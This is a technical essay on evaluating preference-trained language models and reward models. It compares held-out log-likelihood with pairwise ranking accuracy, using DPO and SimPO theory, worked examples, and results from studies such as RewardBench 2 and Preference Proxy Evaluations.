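The threshold depends heavily on the reference policy. If the reference already ranks the pair correctly, *c* is negative and the threshold is above 0.693, so the policy can keep the right ranking even if training slightly reduced the margin between the two responses. If the reference gives both responses the same probability, the threshold is exactly 0.693. Suppose instead that the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and that each extra token lowers its log-probability by 1. Then *c* is 50, and with beta at 0.1 the policy ranks the pair correctly only if the loss is below 0.007, which means predicting the label with more than 99.3% confidence.

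A pair also has less effect on DPO training as its margin grows, because its gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), as Rafailov and colleagues showed. This weight starts at 0.5. By the time the policy's ranking changes, it has fallen to 0.27 if *c* is 10, and to 0.007 if *c* is 50. On pairs that the reference policy gets badly wrong, the weight is therefore close to zero before the ranking is corrected. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed the reference policy's mistakes in their training runs.

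An average loss gives an even weaker guarantee than the loss on a single pair. Chen and colleagues note that Markov's inequality extends their results from single pairs to a dataset. In the easiest case, the reference policy ranks every pair correctly and any loss below 0.693 is enough. With an average loss of 0.5, up to 72% of the pairs could have a loss of 0.693 or more, so the guarantee covers only the other 28%.

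#### Perfect likelihood and the policy

Even a perfect held-out loss doesn't determine the policy. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes the policy that results from fitting true preferences exactly. If a share α of raters prefer response A to response B, the policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

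The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It applies to reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model as well as to DPO, because both have the same ideal solution.

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, 80% of raters prefer A (odds of 4 to 1), and the reference policy gives A a probability of 1%. With beta at 1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference odds by 4 and gives A about 4%. With beta at 0.3, the two responses are about equally likely. With beta at 0.1, the policy multiplies the reference odds by 4 to the power of 10, or about a million, and gives A over 99.9%. All three policies predict exactly the raters' 80% preference for A, so each has an expected held-out loss of 0.500, the entropy floor. But the policy with beta at 1 still writes B, the response most raters reject, about 96% of the time.

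The two theorems together imply that achieving the lowest possible loss sometimes requires the wrong ranking. Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer A, but that *c* is 20 and beta is 0.1. To rank A first, the policy would need an implicit margin of at least 2, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 88%. This overestimates the 80% preference and would raise the expected loss from 0.500 to 0.527. A developer who selects the model with the lowest held-out loss would therefore choose a policy that gives B a higher probability than A. If beta were lowered to 0.05, the policy with the lowest loss would rank A first.

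#### Rankings in released models

Chen and colleagues measured the policy ranking accuracy of several released models on the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a set of human preference comparisons. They also used Theorem 3.1 to calculate, for a range of values of beta, the accuracy each model would have had after ideal training. The table gives the median of these ideal values. The last two columns use each response's log-probability divided by its length.

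| Model | Actual accuracy | Ideal accuracy | Actual, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The actual accuracies are strikingly low, but length probably accounts for part of the shortfall. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and a longer text usually has a lower total probability, which would help explain why the accuracies are below 50% before the adjustment for length and slightly above it afterwards. The ideal accuracies may also be too high, because they were calculated as if a preference were almost certain whenever all the raters of a pair agreed, although a larger group might have been divided.

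*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found a similar mismatch on the UltraFeedback training pairs. Among pairs where a DPO model gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability per token almost half the time. A DPO model can therefore have high pairwise accuracy while its policy ranks responses little better than chance.

Chen and colleagues consider policy ranking accuracy more important in practice than pairwise accuracy, because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference. But they don't recommend policy ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model could become excellent at classifying preference pairs and still write badly.

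### Scoring a DPO model without its reference

Computing implicit rewards for a released DPO model requires its reference policy, which developers don't always identify. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *RewardBench* when they compared DPO models with ordinary reward models. For some models, including Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, the developers said only that the model was "trained with DPO".

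Comparing the policy's own probabilities without the reference is simpler, but it lowered accuracy for all 14 DPO models that Lambert and colleagues tested. The drops ranged from 4.5 to 18 percentage points, with the largest for Mixtral, which fell from 82.2% to 64.2%.

The effect varied with the type of comparison. All 14 models did worse on difficult chat questions and on safety, where scores fell by 10 to 49 points. On reasoning, 11 of the 14 improved slightly or moderately. Many of the reasoning pairs are two pieces of code that differ by only a token or two, so the reference policy has less to correct for.

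Three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat when the researchers removed the reference policy, while most other models lost 6 to 16. The Qwen releases didn't document their reference policy, so the one used for scoring may have been wrong. But removing it also lowered the same models' scores by 27 to 31 points on safety and on difficult chat, so a wrong reference can't be the whole explanation.

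Lambert and colleagues also deliberately scored DPO models with the wrong reference, a similar model with a different base. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. The formula explains why this can be worse than using no reference at all. If π′ is the wrong reference, the score is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}$$

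The first term on the right is the correct implicit reward. The second is the difference in how much probability two language models assign to the text, which is unrelated to preference training and can easily be the larger term.

A missing reference is less of a problem before training than after it. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to use a dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown model. They fine-tuned another model on the chosen responses and used the result as both the starting point and the reference. This gives well-defined implicit rewards, because the policy started from that reference. After a model is released, a substitute reference can't recover what its preference training changed.

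### Removing the reference from training, and dividing by length

Some methods leave the reference out of the training objective too. Chen and colleagues tested a version of DPO that multiplies the reference log-ratio by an adjustable number. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference from the loss. Without the reference, the threshold in Theorem 4.1 is 0.693 for every pair, so a loss below 0.693 always means that the policy ranks the pair correctly. The starting loss then depends on the starting model, because the model's initial probabilities no longer cancel.

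Deleting the reference policy from DPO without changing anything else puts long responses at a disadvantage, because a response's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one per token. When the chosen response is longer, training has to raise the probability of long text by a large amount to overcome this. The reference policy's log-probability contains most of the same length effect, so subtracting it, as DPO does, removes much of the problem.

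SimPO, the method introduced by Meng and colleagues, divides by length instead. Its reward and its loss are

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad \text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})-\gamma\big)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response and γ is a target margin, which asks the chosen response to win by a certain amount. Average log-probabilities usually differ by much less than totals do, so SimPO needs a larger beta than DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5 and a target margin of 0.5 to 1.5.

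Their experiments show how much the division by length matters. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges responses to 805 questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5%. The same model scored 15.1% when trained with DPO and 11.9% when trained with SimPO without the division, which also made its output long and repetitive. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's reference terms thus weakened the correlation with length, but by less than SimPO's division did.

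Researchers disagree about whether the average log-probability per token is the right quantity. Meng and colleagues argue that it is close to what guides generation. It is also commonly used to rank candidate texts in beam search, a method that keeps several partial responses and extends the best ones. Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. Their objection is sound for ordinary sampling, in which the policy draws one token at a time and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Ranking responses by average log-probability can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how often the policy would write them.

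SimPO does not explicitly penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. The trained models stayed fairly close to it anyway, which Meng and colleagues attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied training data. They warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates. They also found that raising the target margin kept improving accuracy on held-out pairs, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell.

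A held-out loss should leave out the target margin γ. With γ at 0.5, a policy that rates two responses equally gives each a 38% probability of winning, so the two probabilities add up to only 76%. The policy's loss is 0.974, but a policy with no preference should have a loss of 0.693. In sport, the Bradley-Terry model can include a similar term for home advantage, which is legitimate because the home team is known before the match. The target margin gives the advantage to the rejected response, which is known only after the pair is labelled.

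### Comparing models with different references or betas

The same policy can have very different losses under different scoring methods. The table uses the earlier worked pair, to which the policy gave log-probabilities of −62 and −57, with assumed lengths of 40 tokens for the chosen response and 30 for the rejected one. The alternative reference policy gives the two responses log-probabilities of −55 and −52.

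| Scoring method | Margin after any target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with the original reference, beta 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| DPO with the original reference, beta 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| DPO with the alternative reference, beta 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| No reference, beta 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| SimPO reward, beta 2 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| SimPO reward, beta 2, target margin 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.598 |

Changing beta when scoring has the same effect as changing the temperature, so a developer who fits a temperature gets the same final loss whichever beta they score with. If they don't fit one, a difference in loss between two DPO models may only mean that one had a better-chosen beta.

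The beta used in training affects how far the policy has to move from the reference policy to achieve a given loss, so two models with identical losses can be at very different distances from where they started. Predicting a preference of 80% requires an implicit margin of 1.39. To reach it, the policy's log-ratio has to move 13.9 nats from the reference policy's if beta is 0.1, but only 1.39 nats if beta is 1.

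Papers also differ in whether "reward gap" includes beta. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, include beta in their definition and then multiply by it again in the loss. Their formula would give the worked pair a loss of 0.668 instead of 0.474. The second beta doesn't affect their method, which uses only the order of the gaps. They use an existing DPO policy and its reference to compute the gap for every pair in a dataset, then train a different model on the pairs with the smallest gaps. In over two-thirds of their tests, a model trained on the 10% of the data selected this way did better than one trained on all of it.

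Losses from models with different references show which model predicts preferences better, provided each model uses its own correct reference and both are tested on the same pairs. Both are then predicting the same labels and have the same entropy floor. The model with the lower loss may still have the worse policy. Suppose a strong model gets only light preference training and ends with a loss of 0.68, while a much weaker model gets thorough training and ends with 0.55. The second has learned more about the labels during training, but the first may still write better answers to every prompt.

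## The case for likelihood as the measure of a reward model

There is a strong argument for using likelihood to measure an ordinary reward model, whose score does not include a reference policy. A model with the lowest possible expected loss exactly predicts the probability that people prefer one response to another. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, those probabilities determine the reward margin between any two responses, and the margins are all a developer needs to work out the best policy for a given beta and reference policy. A reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy can still have margins that are badly wrong.

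### Strength of preference

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. The log score is strictly proper because its expected loss reaches its minimum, the entropy of the labels, only when every predicted probability equals the true one. Accuracy is not, because it treats all predictions on the same side of 50% equally.

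Melo and colleagues defend likelihood on this ground in an appendix, arguing that it takes account of how strong a preference is.

Strength matters because the best policy depends on how much better one response is than another. In the following example, a prompt has three possible responses and beta is 1.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | Best policy, true rewards | Best policy, learned rewards |
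|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2% | 16% |
| B | 49% | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% | 44% |
| C | 50% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 40% |

The learned rewards rank the responses correctly, so they have the same pairwise accuracy as the true rewards. But a policy trained on them writes the worst response 40% of the time instead of 5%, because the reward model barely distinguishes B from C. The error shows up in the expected held-out loss, which is 0.65 instead of 0.20 on comparisons of B with C, and 1.43 instead of 0.69 on comparisons of A with B. Multiplying all the learned rewards by a constant wouldn't recover the right policy, because their relative sizes are wrong.

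The Brier score is also strictly proper, so this argument supports it equally well. The log score has the practical advantage that developers already train reward models to maximise it, so the theory of maximum likelihood applies directly.

### From held-out loss to reward error

A reward model with the lowest possible loss would have exactly the right margins, but no real reward model reaches that loss. It is therefore more useful to know how wrong the margins can be when the loss is slightly above it.

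Call the gap between a model's expected held-out loss and the entropy floor its excess loss. This equals the average divergence between the true preference probability *p* and the predicted probability *q*. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far apart two distributions with a small divergence can be. For two outcomes it gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;2(p-q)^2$$

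The mean squared error in the probabilities is therefore at most half the excess loss. With an excess of 0.01 nats, the root mean square error is at most about 7 percentage points.

The next step converts errors in probability into errors in margin. The slope of the logistic function is σ′(*z*) = σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)), which is 0.25 at zero and shrinks towards zero on both sides. If the true margin *m* and the learned margin *m̂* both lie between −*B* and *B*, the slope between them is at least σ′(*B*), so the probabilities differ by at least σ′(*B*) times the difference in margins. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality gives

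$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m-m)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{\text{excess loss}}{2\,\sigma'(B)^2}$$

If *B* = 2, no true or predicted preference is stronger than 88%, and the slope σ′(2) is 0.105. With an excess of 0.01, the mean squared margin error is then at most 0.45, and the root mean square error is at most about 0.67.

Pinsker's inequality makes this bound looser than necessary. Expanding the divergence directly in terms of the margins gives ½σ′(*z*)(*m̂* − *m*)² for some *z* between *m̂* and *m*. The mean squared error is therefore at most 2 × excess loss / σ′(*B*), which is never worse than the first bound. The table compares the two bounds for an excess loss of 0.01.

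| Largest margin *B* | Strongest preference | Limit on margin error, Pinsker | Limit on margin error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 10.6 | 1.73 |

In the last row, the Pinsker bound is useless, because two margins between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than 10. Even the direct bound weakens as preferences become more one-sided, because log loss is insensitive to margins on one-sided pairs. If 99.9% of raters prefer a response and the model predicts 99%, the margin is off by 2.3 but the excess loss is only 0.007. Predicting 62% when raters are evenly divided gives a margin error of only 0.5 but more than four times the excess loss. So a lower loss lowers the limit on the margin error but doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

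The reverse implication, that small errors in the rewards guarantee small errors in the predicted preferences, is simpler. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. It holds because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds one quarter, so a margin error of 0.4 can change a probability by at most 10 percentage points.

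Whether a margin error of 0.67 is serious depends on β. The best policy multiplies the reference odds between two responses by exp(margin/β), so an error of 0.67 roughly doubles or halves those odds when β is 1, but changes them by a factor of about 800 when β is 0.1. An excess loss of 0.01 can therefore be harmless if the policy is held close to its reference and very damaging if it is not.

A developer can't calculate these limits exactly because the entropy floor is unknown. But the floor is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, so the difference between two models' losses equals the difference between their excess losses. The bound also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and it limits only the average error on pairs like those in the held-out set.

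### From reward error to policy regret

The regret of a policy is the amount by which its true objective falls short of the best policy's. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward *r*, and π̂ the best policy for the learned reward *r̂*, with the same beta and reference policy. According to the learned reward, π̂ does at least as well as π*. It can be worse in reality only to the extent that the learned reward misjudges the difference between the two policies' responses. If *y*\* is a response from π* and *ŷ* is a response from π̂, then

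$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(y^*)-r(\hat y)\big)-\big(\hat r(y^*)-\hat r(\hat y)\big)\Big]\;\le\;\sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon$$

The middle expression is the average margin error on pairs with one response from each policy. On the right, ε is the root mean square margin error on the held-out pairs. The coverage coefficient *C* is the largest ratio between the mean squared margin errors on the two kinds of pair, over all the reward functions under consideration. If the held-out pairs are as informative as the policies' own responses, *C* is 1 and a margin error of 0.67 limits the regret to 0.67. If *C* is 100, the same margin error limits the regret to 6.7.

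Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a more complete version for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only the small final layer that outputs the reward. They first bound the margin error on the training pairs after maximum likelihood training. Apart from a small regularisation term, the bound is proportional to the square root of *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the data halves it. The bound is also inversely proportional to the slope of the logistic function at the largest allowed reward, for the same reason as in the derivation above.

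Their second result multiplies this error by a coverage coefficient to limit the regret of a "pessimistic" policy, one chosen to maximise its worst-case reward across all reward functions reasonably consistent with the comparisons. The advantage of pessimism is that the data need to cover only the best policy's responses, not those of every policy that the learned reward might wrongly rank above it. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

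Without pessimism, the guarantee can fail. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. They suggest that the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy works partly as a substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses the data cover. The case for likelihood therefore depends on coverage, which a developer has to establish separately.

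#### Choosing pairs that make likelihood more useful

The choice of pairs also affects whether improving likelihood improves the policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares the direction in which DPO changes a policy with the direction that would increase the true objective fastest. The two generally differ when both responses in each pair come from the current policy, as is common. The likelihood gradient depends on errors in preference probabilities, whereas the gradient of the true objective depends on errors in margins. Because the logistic curve compresses large margins, the likelihood gradient gives them too little weight.

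Feng and colleagues correct for this by sometimes drawing one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high implicit rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. With suitable prompt weights, the two gradients then point in the same direction, apart from a second-order error. A small change to the policy that lowers the expected loss on such pairs should also raise the true objective.

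They tested a simplified version by training Llama-3.1-8B, using an existing reward model in place of human labellers. When they collected new comparisons after each round of DPO, their method needed over 40% less labelling and computation to match the usual sampling method. The experiment supports likelihood as a training objective on well-chosen pairs, but it did not compare reward models by their held-out loss.

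### Likelihood and policy quality in small experiments

Judging reward models by their loss goes back to early RLHF. Melo and colleagues write that their training objective and model selection follow the early work on summarisation and InstructGPT. They cite that work as evidence that reward models with lower validation loss lead to better policies.

They also tested the relationship themselves in a simple setting. Prompts and responses were numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward was a bell curve that peaked when the two numbers added up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model determined the labels. They trained reward models on progressively larger sets of comparisons, measured each model's held-out log-likelihood, and used each for best-of-N sampling. They calculated how often the selected response had a higher true reward than a response from the original policy. This win rate correlated strongly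 with held-out log-likelihood.

The setting was favorable in several ways. Melo and colleagues say they chose it to avoid the difficulties of optimising a policy and of differences between training data and the policy's outputs. The bell curve's standard deviation of 0.4 also kept the true margins below about 0.95, so no preference could be stronger than about 72%. Held-out loss constrains the margins tightly in this range.

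The experiment also can't show that likelihood is better than accuracy. Larger training sets would normally improve both, so either could explain the higher win rate. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the margins had no direct effect on which response it selected.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used likelihood for a different purpose, to choose how to convert rewards into preference probabilities. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid, then compared short stretches of driving. The usual model assumes that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. The researchers proposed instead that people prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible driving. For example, a van that scrapes a wall while escaping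 a crash may collect less reward than one speeding towards the wall, but its driver made better decisions.

The dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers used the game's actual rewards, fitted only their scale, and tested each model on held-out preferences. The average loss was 0.62 for the usual model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

The model with the lower loss also led to better policies. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into groups of different sizes, used each model to learn a reward function from each group, and computed a near-optimal policy for each reward function. With groups of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better.

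In this case, the option with the higher likelihood on human preferences also led to better behavior. But the comparison involves only two options in one small game, and the policies were nearly equal once there was enough data. The regret model makes no difference in the usual language-model setup, because both models predict the same preference when two complete sequences start from the same place and involve no outside chance, as two finished responses to one prompt do.

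### Held-out loss in large reward models

If likelihood is a good measure, larger reward models trained on more data should have lower losses and produce better policies. Two projects published in 2025 tested parts of this prediction.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, a method for training reward models. In the first stage, the reward model is given a prompt, two responses from one language model and a third from another. It learns to score a pair of responses higher when both come from the same model. The researchers trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, and the validation loss fell smoothly as size increased. Their fitted curve implies that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by about 9%.

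This loss has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but its labels record which language model wrote a response. Human rankings are used only in a second stage of training. After that stage, the 1.8-billion- and 7-billion-parameter reward models had similar accuracy on tests of human preference. Dou and colleagues then used both to train four language models by reinforcement learning. With the larger reward model, all four averaged about 0.6 to 3.6 points higher across 20 benchmarks.

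Accuracy did not show a difference that mattered for the policies. Likelihood might have shown it, but the paper reports only accuracy for the human comparisons, so we can't tell from its results.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the Bradley-Terry loss on people's preferences. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using the difference in votes as the label. They then measured the loss on three groups of other datasets, and the results differed greatly between the groups.

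- On pairs in which one response contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or an irrelevant answer, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of all sizes.
- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
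- On subjective preferences, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose. This group included votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators and labels from GPT-4.

Loss improved most clearly on pairs with a known right answer, and it did not improve with more data on the human preference sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that style was part of the reason. As training progressed, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the labels still favored long, heavily formatted answers. After they adjusted for style and refitted the scale of the rewards, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels. More training data still didn't lower the loss, and they could not fully explain why.

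The reward models were also tested on whether they selected better responses. At various points in training, they chose the best of 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an AI judge scored the choices on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million. Performance on the subjective test sets levelled off at around 3 million.

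A developer who stopped training when the subjective loss levelled off would have missed later gains on Arena Hard and trained too long for AlpacaEval. This is a problem for using a single held-out loss as a general measure of quality. A defender of likelihood can reasonably reply that the three sets of labels reflected different preferences, and that a reward model's loss should predict policy quality only when the same preferences determine both. But then the choice of held-out labels matters as much as the choice of score.

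### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the correlation between reward models' log-likelihood on individual preference pairs and the quality of the language models trained with those reward models. *R-Align* (2026) and *RewardBench 2* (2025) relate reward models to trained policies, but they use accuracy and other benchmark scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports log loss and Brier scores and trains policies with five different rewards, but its task is mathematics, where reference answers determine whether the policy is correct.

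A direct test would need several reward models with similar accuracy but different held-out losses after temperature fitting. It would also need a separately tuned beta for each model. Otherwise, a reward model with larger margins would push its policy further from the reference, and the effect of its scale could be mistaken for an effect of its likelihood.

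## The case for ranking accuracy instead

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of a reward model's scores, and supporters of pairwise accuracy argue that a measure of reward models should reflect this. They say held-out loss can penalise a reward model for a fault that doesn't affect the policy.

Suppose a reward model picks the preferred response in 75% of held-out pairs, and the two rewards in each pair always differ by 1. Its loss is 0.563 nats. Multiplying all its rewards by ten raises the loss to 2.50 nats, far worse than guessing, but the accuracy is still 75% and best-of-N selects the same responses.

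### Training methods that discard the scale

Some training methods also ignore the scale of the rewards. When a reward model labels pairs for DPO, the labels record only which response scored higher. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to each prompt from the policy and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. The original version then divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten has no effect on training.

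GRPO still uses more than the order of the rewards. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the middle one is exactly average, and training pushes its probability neither up nor down. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the middle response is well below average, so training makes it less likely. Ranking accuracy is the same in both cases because the order is the same.

The argument from scale is therefore a good objection to the raw held-out loss, but a much weaker one to a loss computed after fitting a temperature. In the example above, fitting a temperature gives both versions of the reward model a loss of 0.562. Like GRPO, the adjusted loss is unaffected by a change of scale, but it still depends on the relative size of the margins.

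Accuracy also has a practical advantage. *RewardBench 2* notes that reward models can have widely different score ranges, so their raw rewards are not comparable. Accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on which of two responses a model prefers. It also works for language models acting as judges, which often name the better response without giving the probability needed to compute a loss.

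### Predicting votes on trained models

The main evidence for accuracy comes from nine copies of Llama that Frick and colleagues trained with different reward models and put to a public vote. To find out which tests that take little compute would have predicted the results, they built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and computed 12 measures on it.

The benchmark has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 leading language models, with votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from a single model, so a reward model has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones written in much the same style.

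Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the ratings of the trained copies. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, and their published scores give about 0.71 for accuracy over all the votes together. Accuracy on the checkable answers predicted the ratings less well, which makes sense, because voters don't always prefer the correct answer.

They also tried scoring each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, which raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but nine models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77. A standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 among nine models runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

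Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues chose their nine models partly for doing well on it. A test can separate good reward models from bad ones and still fail to rank models that all do well on it.

#### Ranking models and ranking responses

Some of the 12 measures tested whether a reward model ranked the 20 language models correctly when its judgements were averaged over many responses. These rank correlations were almost unrelated to the ratings of the trained copies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the best rank correlation of the nine reward models, at 0.95, and the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, at 57%. The copy of Llama trained with it scored 1173, slightly below the original's 1178.

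This is probably because of how reward models are used in training. All 16 responses to each prompt came from the same copy of Llama, so they were similar in style and quality, and a reward model's ability to recognise the work of a stronger language model did not help it choose between them.

The measures also included a Brier score, which Frick and colleagues computed against the ranking of the 20 language models. This differs from the Brier score for individual pairs described earlier, so it doesn't directly test probabilities against accuracy. It had almost no correlation with the ratings (about −0.06 across the nine models, calculated from the published scores).

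The published Brier score for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B can't have been computed on individual pairs. Whenever a reward model gets a pair wrong, it has given the observed label a probability below 50%, which adds at least 0.25 to the total. Skywork gets 43% of pairs wrong, so its average score on individual pairs would be at least 0.108, but the published score is 0.07. None of the 12 measures was a log loss on individual pairs either, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy is a better predictor than likelihood.

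Its design also favored measures based on order. Each reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random position in that model's ranking, so the size of the rewards could not affect the training data. Frick and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning methods such as PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

Accuracy on human votes has another weakness. A naive baseline that favors longer responses was 59.8% accurate, ahead of three of the nine reward models, including Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B at 59.1%. Yet the copy trained with OffsetBias scored 1200, well above the original. When the shorter response had won, the baseline's accuracy fell to 6%, compared with 54% for OffsetBias.

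### Best-of-N compared with reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* reports a much larger test for best-of-N. The researchers used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with instruction tuning but no preference training, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. They then had each of 113 reward models select the best response to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

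This strongly supports accuracy in the use where the theory is also strongest. The size of the correlation depends on the setup, though. The researchers also tried stronger language models, but most of the 16 responses from those models were already correct, so the reward models had little to choose between. A weaker model made the differences between reward models easier to see.

The RewardBench 2 score combines accuracy with a comparison of margins. One of its six categories covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit there for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and also for having a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. The second criterion compares gaps within one model's scores, so different models don't need a common unit. It is meant to make training push harder towards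 correctness than towards one favorite among equally good answers.

The results for reinforcement learning were quite different. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and tested the policies on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1. The table shows six of the 17. The two right-hand columns cover different sets of tasks, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

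| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu and Skywork preferences | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Tulu preferences | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, Tulu preferences, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu and Skywork preferences | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, Skywork preferences only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

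Accuracy identified the very bad reward models. The researchers had trained three on reversed labels, and these produced the worst policy and two other poor ones. But above a certain level, higher accuracy did not lead to better policies. Nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest score in the group.

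The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did even worse, although they had the highest scores of the 17 on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16. Their policies averaged between 54.5 and 56.4, little better than the starting model. Four other accuracy measures, including both parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, did not predict these poor results either. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model but were post-trained differently. Reward models were much more useful when they shared the policy's lineage and their training prompts resembled those used for PPO.

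The best-of-16 test used responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same model that PPO started from. The Llama-based reward models were therefore good at ordering that model's responses, and the problem arose later. They may have misjudged the new kinds of response the policy wrote as it changed. The size or spread of their rewards may also have been unsuitable, which accuracy does not measure. The researchers repeated these runs with beta at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and found the same gap, but this change is equivalent to making the rewards about 1.5 times larger, so it rules out only a small error of scale.

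The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

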